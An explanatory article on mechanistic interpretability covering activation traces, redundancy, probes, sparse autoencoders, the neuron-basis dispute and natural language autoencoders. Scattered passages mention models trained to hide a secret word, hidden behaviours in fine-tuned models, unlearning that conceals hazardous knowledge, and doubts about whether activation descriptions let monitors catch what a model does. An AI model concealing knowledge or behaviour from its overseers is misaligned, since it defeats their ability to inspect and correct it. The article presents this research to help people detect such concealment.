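# Reading an AI System's Inner States from Its Activations, and When Redundant Patterns Reflect Deliberate Computation

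## What an activation trace is, and what "redundant" and "deliberate" can mean

Large language models are neural networks, which use chains of multiplications and additions to turn a piece of text into a prediction of the text that follows. Developers design the training process, but training produces the mechanism, so a finished model comes with no explanation of how it works. Researchers can still record every number the network computes while it processes an input, and together these numbers make up an *activation trace*. The field that studies these traces is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

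Much of the interest in activation traces comes from safety. A model may carry information that never appears in its output, such as a plan or a representation that it is being tested, and researchers might find it in the trace. But much of a trace looks superfluous. The same information appears in several places, researchers can delete parts without any visible effect, and some activity has no evident function. Such a pattern might be a leftover of training, a backup, or part of a computation that the model carries out because the task requires it. Telling these apart is hard partly because "redundant" and "deliberate" each have several meanings.

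### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a short prompt is enough to illustrate their parts. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studies how models complete sentences like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly using Pythia-2.8b, a small open model with 32 layers.

The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has about a dozen. The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, which is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector kept separately at every token position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Layers pass information to one another only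 by adding to the stream and reading from it, and the stream itself does no processing.

Each layer contains a set of *attention heads* followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It multiplies the stream at each of those positions by a matrix, takes the weighted average, multiplies that by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. So if a head at the last token, "of", puts nearly all its weight on "Colosseum", it carries information from there to the position where the model must produce the answer.

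The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its *neurons* takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a simple non-linear function (the most basic version sets negative values to zero), and adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by the result. Meng and colleagues, whose work Chughtai and colleagues build on, found that the early MLPs add facts about the subject to the stream at the subject's last token. A position can draw only on text to its left, so the later words "country of" cannot affect this step. The stream at "Colosseum" therefore holds many facts about the Colosseum, including its location in Rome and Italy, whatever question follows.

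After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The software then picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

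The final stream is a sum, and the step from stream to logits is linear apart from a rescaling, so a researcher can split the logit for "Italy" into the amounts that each head and each MLP contributed directly. Many of the findings about redundancy rely on this decomposition.

### Weights, activations and the size of a trace

The matrices are the model's *weights*. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. Everything the model computes with them is an *activation*, and activations change with the input. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" leaves the weights unchanged but changes the numbers in the stream from that token onward. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, describes the learned parameters as implementing an algorithm that transforms activations step by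 step into an output. A trace records one execution of that algorithm on one input, not the algorithm itself.

Even one execution produces a large trace. If a model with 60 layers and a residual stream 8,000 numbers wide processes a text of 1,000 tokens, recording the stream once per layer at each position yields 60 × 1,000 × 8,000 = 480 million numbers, close to a gigabyte at two bytes each. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so recording their activations adds another 1.92 billion numbers, and the attention weights add more.

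The 480 million numbers contain far fewer than 480 million separate facts, because each snapshot of the stream is the previous snapshot plus one layer's additions. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the stream until a later layer removes it. If layer 10 writes "this text is in Spanish" and nothing deletes it, a reader of the trace will find it in about 50 snapshots, though the model wrote it only once.

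### Features as directions, and superposition

Researchers reading the residual stream look for *directions* rather than single entries, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but completely different entries. On this view a *feature*, meaning a property such as "French" or "plural", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. The standard illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) formalise this view and concede that nobody has a satisfactory definition of "feature". They offer three working definitions and advise against settling on one too early.

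A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold more than two features if their directions may overlap. This is called *superposition*. Suppose three features A, B and C point from the centre of a circle at 120 degrees to one another, with A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). We measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction entry by entry and adding the products. When only A is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative readings to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When A and B occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the same step are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features register at half strength. When all three occur at once, the directions cancel and the activation is zero.

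The scheme works as long as features rarely coincide. If each of the three is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As features became sparser, such networks began to store extra ones along overlapping directions. The researchers acknowledged that it is unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones.

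That doubt became a dispute in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that superposition, the leading explanation of why single neurons respond to apparently unrelated things, was mostly wrong. Superposition was also why researchers had turned from neurons to learned dictionaries of features. One much-cited image neuron responds to animal faces and to the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata reinterprets it as a detector of pointed shapes, which also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the essay's estimate that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reached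 a compatible result by another route, finding that MLP neurons describe a computation as sparsely as learned features do. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has cautioned that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. The dispute mainly concerns neurons. Whichever side is right, a reader of the residual stream still needs directions, because the stream has no privileged entries.

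### What counts as an inner state

In practice, "inner state" means information in the activations that helps explain what the model does. Using the term this way doesn't require claiming that the model has a mind. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanism to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

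A model that answers "8" to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has probably used "spider" as an intermediate step, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows something similar in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", it applies the model's final unembedding to the stream at intermediate layers, as if the computation stopped there. "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

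Finding "spider" in the stream does not show that the answer depends on it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a pattern that has no effect on the answer to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the pattern. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the "spider" pattern in Claude for an equally strong "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The *J-Space* article sets three requirements for claiming to have found an internal representation: a way to identify it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the same representation is used in different contexts. Many published "states" meet only the first requirement.

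Some states also have no convenient name. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. Anyone searching its activations for a carried digit would not have found one.

### Four ways to look redundant

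Some redundancy is *copied information*. The repeated snapshots of a residual stream are a trivial case. Attention heads make more interesting copies when they carry the same content to several positions, and newer architectures allow still more copying. Hyper-connections, for example, replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones and mix them at each layer. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four such streams, numbered 0 to 3, to test whether similar streams can substitute for one another. They set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this undid. With streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 undid 81 per cent of the damage on average and restoring stream 2 undid 75. With streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent but restoring stream 1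 only 67, although the two streams' contents were fairly similar by a standard measure. Peng and colleagues call the first pair redundant and the second asymmetric. The difference between a 6-point gap and a 15-point gap looks more like one of degree, and it comes from one small model. Still, the experiment makes it harder to infer that two copies have the same function because their contents are similar.

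A pattern can also look redundant because removing it changes nothing. The part may be idle on this input but active on others, something downstream may compensate for the loss, or the test may have put back what it removed. Chughtai and colleagues give an example of the last case. Some heads in their model respond to the words "country of" and raise the logits of many countries at once, almost regardless of the subject. When the researchers overwrote the outputs of the strongest of these heads with outputs recorded in other runs, performance did not drop on average. They reasonably concluded that the heads do not depend on the subject. The result does not show that the heads do nothing, since the replacement outputs presumably raised the logits of countries just as the originals had.

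"Redundant" can also mean that there are *several routes to one answer*. For the Colosseum prompt, Chughtai and colleagues found four. Subject heads draw facts about the Colosseum from its token, relation heads raise the logits of countries in general, mixed heads do both, and the MLPs also raise the logits of many countries. All four raise "Italy", but that doesn't make any one of them dispensable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subject head adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". Neither head singles out "Italy", but together they give it 4 and each rival 2, which makes it 7.4 times as likely as either. The right answer wins because the routes overlap on it and differ in their errors.

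The last appearance is *activity with no visible content*, where a neuron fires or a head writes and nobody can say what the activity represents. Sometimes the content is there and the observer has missed it. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to the letters "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali, which seemed unrelated. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali led back to "pr" as well. In other cases the activity may free up space in the stream, which is scarce. Elhage and colleagues saw hints in 2021 that some neurons and heads do this by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. A reader looking for concepts would find none in such a component, but later layers might work worse without it.

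### Three questions inside "deliberate"

Calling a pattern deliberate can mean that it affects the model's behaviour, that training shaped it because of that effect, or that the model produces it when the task requires it. A system much simpler than a language model can satisfy one of these claims without the others.

Suppose a building has two water pumps. One runs all day, and the other is a spare that starts when a switch detects falling pressure. Disconnecting the spare on an ordinary day doesn't affect the taps, but an engineer installed it for its effect on the water pressure, and it starts when the main pump fails. If an electrician wires the switch wrongly, the spare is still there for the same reason, but it no longer starts when the pressure falls. In a second building, both pumps run all the time. Both affect the flow, and the engineer chose them for that effect, but neither responds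 to demand. In either building, heat from a running pump may also keep a nearby pipe from freezing, a useful effect that nobody installed the pump to have.

Training, rather than an engineer, shapes a model's individual parts. It changes each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error of the model's predictions. Training shaped a pattern *because of* an effect if that effect reduced the error and the weights that produce the pattern grew or survived for that reason. Otherwise, the pattern is a by-product. A single trace cannot distinguish these cases because it records only the trained model's activity, not its training history.

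Whether a model brings in a pattern when the task calls for it depends on how the pattern varies across tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper behind Anthropic's spider experiment, distinguishes deliberate from automatic processing by function. In deliberate processing, the model can report the content, summon it on instruction, and use it in many different operations. The paper proposes that such content is held in a small part of the activations, the "J-space", and takes no position on whether any experience accompanies it. *Deliberate computation* in this sense means that the model represents content because the task needs it and can use that content flexibly.

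The three answers can differ in real models too. When Pythia-2.8b is given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of its subject heads still significantly raises the logit for "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues call a misfire. The head therefore affects the output. Training probably shaped it to have that effect, because raising the same logit reduces the error on questions about sport, though the researchers examined a finished model and did not follow its training. But this prompt should be completed with a country, and the head raises the logit for "basketball" anyway.

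The spider pattern in Claude looks like a better candidate. Swapping it for the ant pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6, which shows that the answer depends on it. But the swap doesn't show that the question about legs activated the pattern, because a model that activated "spider" at every mention of webs, whatever the question, would also have changed its answer.

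## Finding a state with probes, neurons and feature dictionaries

Before Anthropic's researchers could swap "spider" for "ant", they had to find the pattern for "spider" among the other numbers in the trace. The usual candidates are a direction fitted to labelled examples, a single neuron, or a feature from a dictionary that a second network learns. The choice matters for questions about redundancy because some methods introduce duplicates and others miss real ones.

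### Fitting a linear probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which it needs to choose between "is" and "are". They write 1,000 sentence openings such as "The parent" and "The parents", and label each one 0 for singular or 1 for plural. They run every opening through the model and record the residual stream at one layer and position, say layer 12 at the last token. Each example is then a labeled list of numbers, h, whose length is the width of the stream, for example 4,096.

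A linear probe has one weight for each of these numbers, plus an offset b. Its score for an example is z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts to a probability that the subject is plural. A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a score of 2 gives 88 per cent. Fitting starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the correct labels, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The fitted weights w define a direction in activation space, which is the researchers' candidate for "plural".

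The probe's accuracy on those 1,000 openings means very little. It has 4,097 adjustable numbers, so training can almost always fit 1,000 labels perfectly, even if they were assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore test the probe on examples left out of training. If "parents" and "secretaries" occur in both sets, the probe may succeed by recognising those two words. Testing it on new nouns checks whether it has found something more like plurality.

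### Decodable information and used information

A probe's high score on held-out examples shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses it. For example, a grammar benchmark that Arora and colleagues use includes the fragment "The athlete that the managers like". The next verb has to agree with "athlete", so the model should prefer "does" to "do". But one token earlier, the model needed the grammatical number of "managers" to choose "like" over "likes", and that information may remain in its activations. A probe at "like" could well recover the number of both nouns, though only the number of "athlete" should affect the next word.

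The difficulty remains even when the model uses the property, because the activations may contain it twice. Suppose that two coordinates of the stream, a and b, both equal +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. Later layers add 3a to the logit of "are", and nothing uses b. A probe on these coordinates computes w_a·a + w_b·b. Since a and b always have the same value, s, the score is (w_a + w_b)·s, which equals s whenever the weights sum to one. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and even (5, −4) therefore make identical predictions on every sentence, and more data won't distinguish them.

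The software still returns a single answer, usually because it penalises large weights. The squared weights sum to 1 for (1, 0) and to 0.5, the minimum, for (0.5, 0.5), so the even split comes from the penalty and doesn't show which copy the model uses. Noise can make the result more misleading. If each copy has its own random error, with a variance of 0.4 in a and 0.1 in b, the most accurate weights that sum to one are 0.2 for a and 0.8 for b, so the probe relies mainly on the copy that the model doesn't use. An intervention would show which copy the model uses, because setting a to zero removes the contribution to "are", while setting b to zero changes nothing.

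Researchers working on earlier language models proposed two remedies. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses probes powerful enough to learn a task by themselves. In their *control task*, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are meaningless, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task *selectivity*, and found that some popular probes had high accuracy but low selectivity. However, the control doesn't test whether the model uses the pattern the probe finds, so in the example with two copies, a perfectly selective probe could still point at b.

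*Amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, directly tests whether a model uses a property. It fits a probe, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats this on what is left until no linear probe can recover the property. It then measures how much worse the model's predictions have become. With the two copies, a probe with weights (1, 0) leads to the deletion of a, and the next probe finds b. Deleting both removes the property and its contribution to "are", so the model must have used the property, though the test doesn't show which copy. Elazar and colleagues found that how easily a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much removing it worsened predictions. Deleting a direction also deletes whatever else lies along it, so they compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions.

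Researchers now mostly treat detecting a state and explaining what the model uses as separate tasks. A probe that flags harmful text only has to be accurate, and other methods rarely outperform probes at this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. To explain what the model uses, researchers treat the probe's direction as a hypothesis. They test it by changing the activation along that direction, or by copying in its value from another run, and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

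### Dictionaries that produce their own duplicates

A probe can find only properties that someone has labeled, but a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each direction seems to represent. Anthropic (2023) justified this approach by arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

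For an activation x, the SAE first computes how strongly each feature is present: fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ). The list wᵢ, called the *encoder* direction, determines when feature i fires. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the *decoder* direction dᵢ is what the feature contributes when it does fire. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

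The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that pushes most features to zero on any given input. A popular alternative called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features. A typical SAE for a stream 4,096 numbers wide might have 262,144 features, of which 32 are active at each token.

This objective doesn't require one feature per concept. Suppose that every decoder direction has length 1, and that an activation contains the direction for "colour" at strength 3. A single colour feature can reconstruct this component by firing at 3, for a penalty of 3λ. If the dictionary contains the same direction twice, the two features can fire at 1 and 2, with the same reconstruction and total penalty. TopK discourages this because the pair takes up two of the 32 places. But neither version discourages having two colour features that fire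 on different inputs, such as one for descriptions of clothes and another for descriptions of paint. Only one of them fires on any given input, at 3, so the pair adds no penalty and takes up no extra place.

The sparsity penalty can even favor a dictionary that mixes concepts. Every spider is an animal, so an SAE with separate "animal" and "spider" features at right angles needs both to represent the word "spider". If each has strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. If the "spider" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can represent the word at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The "animal" feature then doesn't activate on spiders, so anyone reading the dictionary might conclude that the model doesn't represent spiders as animals. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. In *feature splitting*, a related effect, a larger dictionary replaces one general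 feature with several narrower ones.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured how common such duplicates are in more than 600 SAEs from seven families, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 131,000 features. They counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. They also ranked features by *dominance*, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter, which a researcher will meet most often, had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. The ratio was above 1 in 71.5 per cent of the SAEs. In SAEs of the standard type, about a quarter of the ten most dominant features had a redundant partner among the dominant ones.

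Dominant features were also slightly harder to describe. Zhang and Wang gave a language model a written description of a feature and three passages, and asked it to rank the passages by how strongly the feature fired. It ranked all three correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap was 5 to 6 points for TopK and its variant BatchTopK, about 1 point for the standard architecture, and not statistically significant for Gated and JumpReLU. This doesn't show that Gated and JumpReLU are better, since their default settings may have left far more features active. On synthetic data with controlled sparsity, JumpReLU had the largest gap.

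Zhang and Wang say they have not established whether redundancy grows or shrinks with model size. The main language models they studied have 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They also checked some SAEs on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but only for the gap in describability.

In an SAE on the small model Pythia-160M, for example, one of two duplicate features fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions only 0.21. In one sample they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the activations in prompts where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the logit of the same word, "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. They call this pattern *feature sharding*, because one direction is divided among features that fire in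 different contexts. Of all the pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5 per cent fired at largely separate positions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, attributes duplicate features to weak sparsity pressure, unbalanced training data and training runs that settle in a poor solution. It suggests detecting them by looking for features that activate together. This should catch duplicates that activate on the same inputs, but it would miss those that activate on different inputs.

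Some of this redundancy comes from how the SAE is trained. *C2R* (2026) describes an extra training constraint that significantly lowers the overlap between SAE features compared with BatchTopK. The language model is the same in both cases, so the additional overlap can't be a property of the model. The features also depend on the random starting point. Zhang and Wang cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Two similar features in a dictionary are therefore weak evidence that the model stores anything twice.

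### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An SAE with 262,144 features has too many to inspect by hand, so researchers usually score them automatically. A language model is given passages in which a feature fires and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict whether the feature fires on marked tokens in other passages. If its predictions are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

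Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores of this kind depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The random copies cannot predict text, but at 6.9 billion parameters their features scored about as well as the trained model's, and measures of reconstruction were often similar too. In the smallest models, the random copies did noticeably worse. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell close to chance.

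One possible explanation is that each token still has its own consistent starting vector in a random network, so a feature can fire on "Colosseum" and be correctly described as doing so. Words are also sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions. If an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the features present and D contains their directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse features along new directions. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they left open whether this matters more than the sparsity already in the inputs.

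Heap and colleagues did distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features respond to meanings that many words can express. In random models it stayed low because most features detected only one or a few tokens. SAEs on trained models can therefore contain learned structure that average scores don't reveal. But a good score is not evidence that training shaped a feature, and anyone who claims it did should run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model.

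### The dispute over single neurons

Dictionaries can introduce duplicates and artefacts, which is a reason to return to the model's own neurons. The main objection used to be that explanations would need too many neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons should have used each neuron's activation instead of the MLP's output, in which the final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. On the grammar benchmark, switching to activations made the necessary sets of units about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

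To test a chosen set of neurons, they first fix all the others at their average values and measure how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survives. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 logits, the model with every neuron averaged prefers it by 0, and the model with only the chosen set intact prefers it by 3.8, the set's *faithfulness* is 0.95. Then they average the chosen set and leave the rest intact, which should leave almost no preference. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons at each token position, a set of around 200 came close to perfect on both tests.

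Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, claiming that most neurons can be read one at a time. He says a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things usually began by detecting one thing and extended from there, as when a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He calls this recursive generalisation. Under superposition, by contrast, the things that share a neuron needn't be related. He adds that his figure of 90 per cent depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job. thezvi points out that it is unfair to compare this figure with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata's team could interpret in 2023, partly because the models differ. Cammarata's new audit of the original model, GPT-2 XL, allows a closer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in that audit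 had one main meaning. Because the model is the same, the higher figure must come from better tools, a looser criterion, or both.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) provides evidence that depends less on such judgements. It examines what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in another about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Without knowing what the neuron adds, the mixture of prompts would look arbitrary. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, though neurons may still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but the neurons involved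 mostly represented related concepts. This redundancy is in the model's own neurons and was not introduced by a feature dictionary.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda was less impressed, calling the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and that he thought its test for a single meaning was too loose. In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) are more guarded and accept that some neurons have several meanings.

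Part of the disagreement may be about where superposition occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Counting neurons supports the claim about the residual stream. A model with 60 layers of 32,000 neurons each has 1.92 million neurons at each position. They all write to a stream 8,000 numbers wide, so their output directions can't all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron has exactly one meaning.

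A harder problem for the neuron view is the number of neurons an explanation would need. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the active experts' neurons to zero at each token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss in 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

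These figures are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, which account for one contrast, between two forms of a verb in sentences built from templates, with everything else held at its average. The 286,000 are needed to keep predictions nearly unchanged on ordinary text. Explaining behaviour that people worry about, such as deception, probably takes a number somewhere in between, and the behaviour may depend on combinations. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a dangerous plan only when it fires together with one for socks, so accurate labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan.

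Neurons have helped to explain some behaviour more complex than grammar. Shone and Dunlap used them to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models (models that have been trained further). They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. In both cases they could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, so they only had to search what the extra training had changed. A researcher who has only a single trace of an unfamiliar behaviour can't make this comparison.

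## Translating activations into sentences

Several methods turn activations into words, which gives researchers a starting point even without labels or an original model for comparison. In most of these methods, a second language model writes the words, and it can draw on its own knowledge or invent details. The results are easy to read but may not be an accurate transcript of the thoughts of the model being studied.

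### Word lists and trained decoders

The simplest translation method, the *logit lens*, applies the model's final unembedding at intermediate layers, and it revealed "spider" in Gemma. nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and found that GPT-2's provisional predictions became more sensible from layer to layer, often coming close to the final one long before the last layer. But the lens shows only content that is already in the form of a next-word prediction. When a prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it, the lens showed "plasma" only in the last few layers, although the model must have carried the word in some form all along.

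A ranking of single words also can't express something like "the user is probably a beginner". Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, therefore trained a language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The main obstacle was that nobody had a collection of activations with correct descriptions, so they generated activations from prompts whose content they already knew. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a commercial language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, together with a question and answer about it. The researchers record the target model's activations while it processes the prompt, then train the decoder to answer the question from those activations.

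Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded the training data to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions from existing classification datasets and a task in which the decoder receives the activations of a few tokens and must produce the text just before or after them. They then tested the decoder on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. Although the word was not in the prompt, the decoder named it 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. But it often guessed wrongly without expressing doubt.

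Both approaches still depend on questions whose answers researchers can plant or check. The decoder can also build a plausible answer from the question itself, whether or not the activation contains an answer.

### The natural language autoencoder

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no labelled answers, because it tests each description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made one from two modified copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with an activation h inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs, z. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target cut off after the layer that h came from, reads z and produces a new vector, ĥ. It never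 receives h, so its only information about the activation comes from the text.

Training adjusts both models to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because its output consists of separate words, and there is no such thing as a slightly different word through which to pass back a small correction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, each earns a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls, and training makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely.

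They report the quality of reconstruction as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares the error with that of a system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

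Unmodified copies of the target made poor starting points because they had never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and they produced nonsense. So the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to describe what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8 in NLAs for three Claude models.

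### What the reconstruction score leaves unchecked

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style it learned in the warm start. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

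A description whose words keep their ordinary meanings can still be false. If a passage concerns a Korean dynasty and the verbalizer adds the name of a king whom the passage never mentions, the reconstructor may produce almost the same vector with or without the name. The reward then barely changes, so training does little to remove the name. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does.

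Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this difference in one released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor to choose between descriptions. The reconstructor picked an activation's own description over that of an activation from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When Denamganaï altered a single claim in the description to contradict the conversation, the reconstructor picked the unaltered version only 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance.

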